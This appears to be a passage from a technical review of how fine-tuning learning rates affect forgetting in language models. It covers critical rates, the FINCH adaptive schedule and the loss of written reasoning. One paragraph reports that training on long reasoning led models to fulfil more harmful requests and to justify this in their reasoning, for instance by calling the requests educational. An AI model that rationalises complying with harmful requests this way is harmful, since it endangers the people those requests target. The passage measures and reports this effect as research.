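Kalra and colleagues measured this on the pretrained OLMo-2 7B for mixtures of mathematical and pretraining text. For each mixture, every task they tracked has its own critical rate, and the lowest of these is the largest learning rate that harms none of the tasks. The pretraining loss had by far the lowest critical rate in mixtures with little pretraining text, while the mathematics tests had the lowest in mixtures with almost no mathematics. The critical rates were about equal when pretraining text made up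 about 70% of the mixture, so that mixture allows the largest learning rate.

They then trained the model on a billion tokens of each mixture at a range of learning rates. GSM8K scores improved most above the critical rate for pretraining text, while MMLU scores held up best below it. The best compromise was 60% pretraining text at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, close to what the measurement had suggested.

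The large-step solution is therefore preferable for a model that only has to do mathematics. If the model also has to keep its general knowledge, the developer can either use smaller steps or add old text to the training data (replay). These runs trained on the same number of tokens rather than to the same loss, so the high-rate models may have scored better on GSM8K because they had learned more. That is still an advantage for a developer with a fixed budget, but it doesn't show that large steps lead to a better solution at the same loss.

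### A higher rate that did better on general tests

The clearest result against small steps comes from training a model to reason at length. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, finetuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. One pass at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ lowered the model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 64.2 to 54.3, while one pass at 10⁻⁵ lowered it to 40.5. The model trained at the lower rate also did worse on mathematics, programming and truthfulness, and a second pass at that rate raised its IFEval score by only about a point.

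This may not contradict the matched-loss finding of Rofin and colleagues, because the runs had different amounts of training. Ren and colleagues don't report their training losses. In their longer run of eight passes, with a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, IFEval fell sharply within the first 20 steps and then recovered. A run with a low learning rate could score worse simply because it was still near the bottom of this dip.

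One way to check is to add up the learning rates of all the steps in a run, which at low rates is a rough measure of how far training has progressed. The sums below are estimates that assume every run used the default schedule, in which the rate rises for the first tenth of the run and then falls to zero. MATH500 is a test of the kind of mathematics the model was learning:

| Point in training | Sum of learning rates | MATH500 | IFEval |
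|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 0 | 77.8 | 64.2 |
| Long run, step 20 | 0.0002 | 68.2 | 35.6 |
| 10⁻⁵, one pass | 0.0004 | 82.2 | 40.5 |
| Long run, step 40 | 0.0006 | 88.1 | 45.4 |
| 10⁻⁵, two passes | 0.0008 | 88.9 | 41.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵, one pass | 0.0020 | 90.5 | 54.3 |
| Long run, step 80 | 0.0024 | 90.6 | 58.2 |
| Long run, step 160 | 0.0063 | 93.4 | 61.7 |
| Long run, step 640 | 0.0160 | 95.3 | 68.4 |

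After step 20, the MATH500 scores are in the same order as the sums, and so are the IFEval scores, with one exception. Most of the gap between the two learning rates therefore seems to come from one run being further along than the other.

Unmatched comparisons usually make the slow run look better than it is, because it has had less time to damage the model's abilities. When an ability dips and then recovers, the bias reverses, because the slow run may have reached the dip but not the recovery.

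The exception in the table, the run with two passes at 10⁻⁵, had about the same MATH500 score as the long run at step 40, but its IFEval score was four points lower. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, a judge model rated 63.6% of the low-rate run's answers as helpful, compared with 77.9% for the long run at step 40. MATH500 is only a stand-in for the training loss, and the low-rate result appears to come from a single run, but the lower rate shows no advantage here at a similar stage of learning.

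The dip also seems to be partly caused by something other than forgetting. At step 20 of the long run, the average answer on IFEval had grown from 3,700 tokens to 28,300, close to the limit of 32,768, because the model had started to imitate long reasoning before it had learned to finish it. More training fixed this, and the final IFEval score was higher than before finetuning. The base model had no instruction training, so the general tests partly measure skills that the finetuning was teaching. When a test measures a skill the model is still learning, larger steps or longer training can raise the score, and staying close to the base model doesn't help.

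Training too long at a high rate also hurt performance. When Ren and colleagues held the rate at 10⁻⁴ for 16 passes, scores fell on most tests, including mathematics. Sixteen passes at 5 × 10⁻⁵ with the usual decay did not cause this decline.

Safety didn't recover along with the other abilities. In all three models that Ren and colleagues tested, training on long reasoning substantially increased the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled. Training on the same problems and solutions without the long reasoning weakened safety much less. The trained models' reasoning often justified complying instead of refusing, for instance on the grounds that the request was for educational purposes. Signs of this appeared in 67.3% of responses to harmful requests after training with long reasoning, in 31.0% after training without it, and in 6.3% before finetuning. A developer who trains longer to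 get past the dip therefore has to test safety separately.

### Small steps only while the loss is high

The rate doesn't have to be the same throughout a run. FINCH, the loss-adaptive method from *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, sets the learning rate at each step to

η = min(η_base / √(L̄ + ε), η_max)

where L̄ is a running average of the training loss, ε is a tiny constant and η_max is a cap of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The user chooses η_base. If it is 10⁻⁵, the learning rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶ at a loss of 4, 10⁻⁵ at a loss of 1 and 2 × 10⁻⁵ at a loss of 0.25. It reaches the cap at a loss of 0.04. This is roughly the reverse of the usual schedule, which lowers the rate as training goes on.

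This formula keeps the main term of the forgetting limit, which is proportional to η√L, roughly constant throughout the run.

Experiments on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B compared FINCH with standard finetuning and with a small fixed learning rate. The models learned facts about invented authors, chemistry, and how to follow instructions in Galician, which neither had seen much of. Score changes on four general tests were averaged for each of the six pairings of model and task, then added up. The total drop was 61.9 points for standard finetuning, 4.9 for the small fixed rate and 3.9 for FINCH, a 93% reduction from standard finetuning. The small fixed rate therefore protected old abilities almost as well as FINCH did, but the two differed in how much the models learned.

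Joshi and colleagues' joint score makes this visible. For the tasks where the results are accuracies, it comes to:

| New task and model | Small fixed rate | Standard finetuning | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, Qwen3-4B | 10.8 | 20.4 | 29.9 |
| Invented facts, Llama-3-8B | 15.3 | 21.5 | 30.3 |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-4B | 28.1 | 22.4 | 34.2 |
| Chemistry, Llama-3-8B | 13.3 | 7.9 | 20.1 |

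Of the two ordinary methods, the small rate is better for chemistry and the standard rate for invented facts, even though the score counts forgetting in full. This fits the earlier suggestion that small steps work poorly for teaching a model entirely new facts.

FINCH does best in all four rows, but the comparison favours it somewhat. The researchers chose the settings for standard finetuning by performance on the new task alone, the same rule under which Joshi and colleagues' model lost 7.1 points on chemistry. Their small rate was the largest at which the model forgot less than two points on average. A fixed rate between these two might have had a better joint score than either, so the experiments would be more convincing if they included a fixed rate chosen by that score.

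FINCH also preserved some abilities that the general tests don't cover. After Qwen3-4B learned the invented facts, its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 13.9 points with standard finetuning and by 2.6 with FINCH. Its ability to recognise made-up answers fell by 9.8 points with standard finetuning and rose by 3.3 with FINCH. Its stated confidence became less reliable under both methods, but the decline was smaller with FINCH.

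Capping the size of the gradient, a common safeguard against large updates, was a poor substitute for lowering the learning rate. With a cap 100 times stricter, Qwen3-4B learned almost as many of the facts and forgot almost as much. This is expected with AdamW, whose rescaling cancels most of a uniform reduction in the gradients but not a reduction in the learning rate.

### The cost of small steps, and a loss they did not prevent

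Small steps take more computing time, since a tenfold lower rate needs about ten times as many steps for the same progress. By this estimate, Ren and colleagues' eight passes at 5 × 10⁻⁵ would correspond to about 40 passes at 10⁻⁵. Few developers would pay for that much computing on a dataset with long written reasoning.

Smaller batches give more steps for a similar amount of computation. Batches of 16 give four times as many updates as batches of 64 for the same number of examples, although the computation is harder to spread across many processors. All three of Joshi and colleagues' best SFT settings used batches of 16. Adding a third pass instead increases training computation by 50%, and it did not close the gap in their experiments.

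Extra passes over the data can be useful. Ren and colleagues compared two runs of 640 steps with the same batch size, one using 2,560 examples eight times and the other using 20,480 examples once. The run that repeated its data did better on most tests, scoring 61.7% against 48.0% on competition mathematics and 63.4% against 59.8% on IFEval. A developer with little data and a low learning rate may therefore lose less from repeating the data than one might expect, at least when the data contain long reasoning.

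A low rate protects abilities that the finetuning data leave alone, but it does much less to protect a habit that the data train the model to drop. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) finetuned four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The training data were chemistry questions whose answers contained explanations but no separate reasoning. They used LoRA with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, so the steps were small, since LoRA usually needs higher rates than full finetuning.

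Even so, two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped writing any valid reasoning on chemistry questions, while their accuracy rose to 50–57%. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B still wrote valid reasoning for 60% of the questions and answered 98% of those correctly, so it could still reason but did so less often. Its overall accuracy was 80%, which means it got only about 53% right on the rest.

Twist and colleagues also compared rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ to check whether the loss of reasoning depends on one setting. Because these rates span only a fourfold range, the sweep can't show how the much larger steps that caused severe forgetting in other experiments would affect the loss of reasoning.

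At a fixed learning rate, the way the training data represented the missing reasoning made a large difference. After training on answers alone, Llama-R1-8B wrote no valid reasoning on the chemistry questions. When each training answer began with an empty reasoning block, it wrote valid reasoning for 71% of them. Qwen3-8B did better without the block. Twist and colleagues then excluded the empty block from the loss, so that training no longer rewarded the model for leaving its reasoning empty. With this change, Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-7B and Llama-R1-8B kept much more of their reasoning on the chemistry questions, but the fourth model, Olmo-3-7B, still often broke off its reasoning early.
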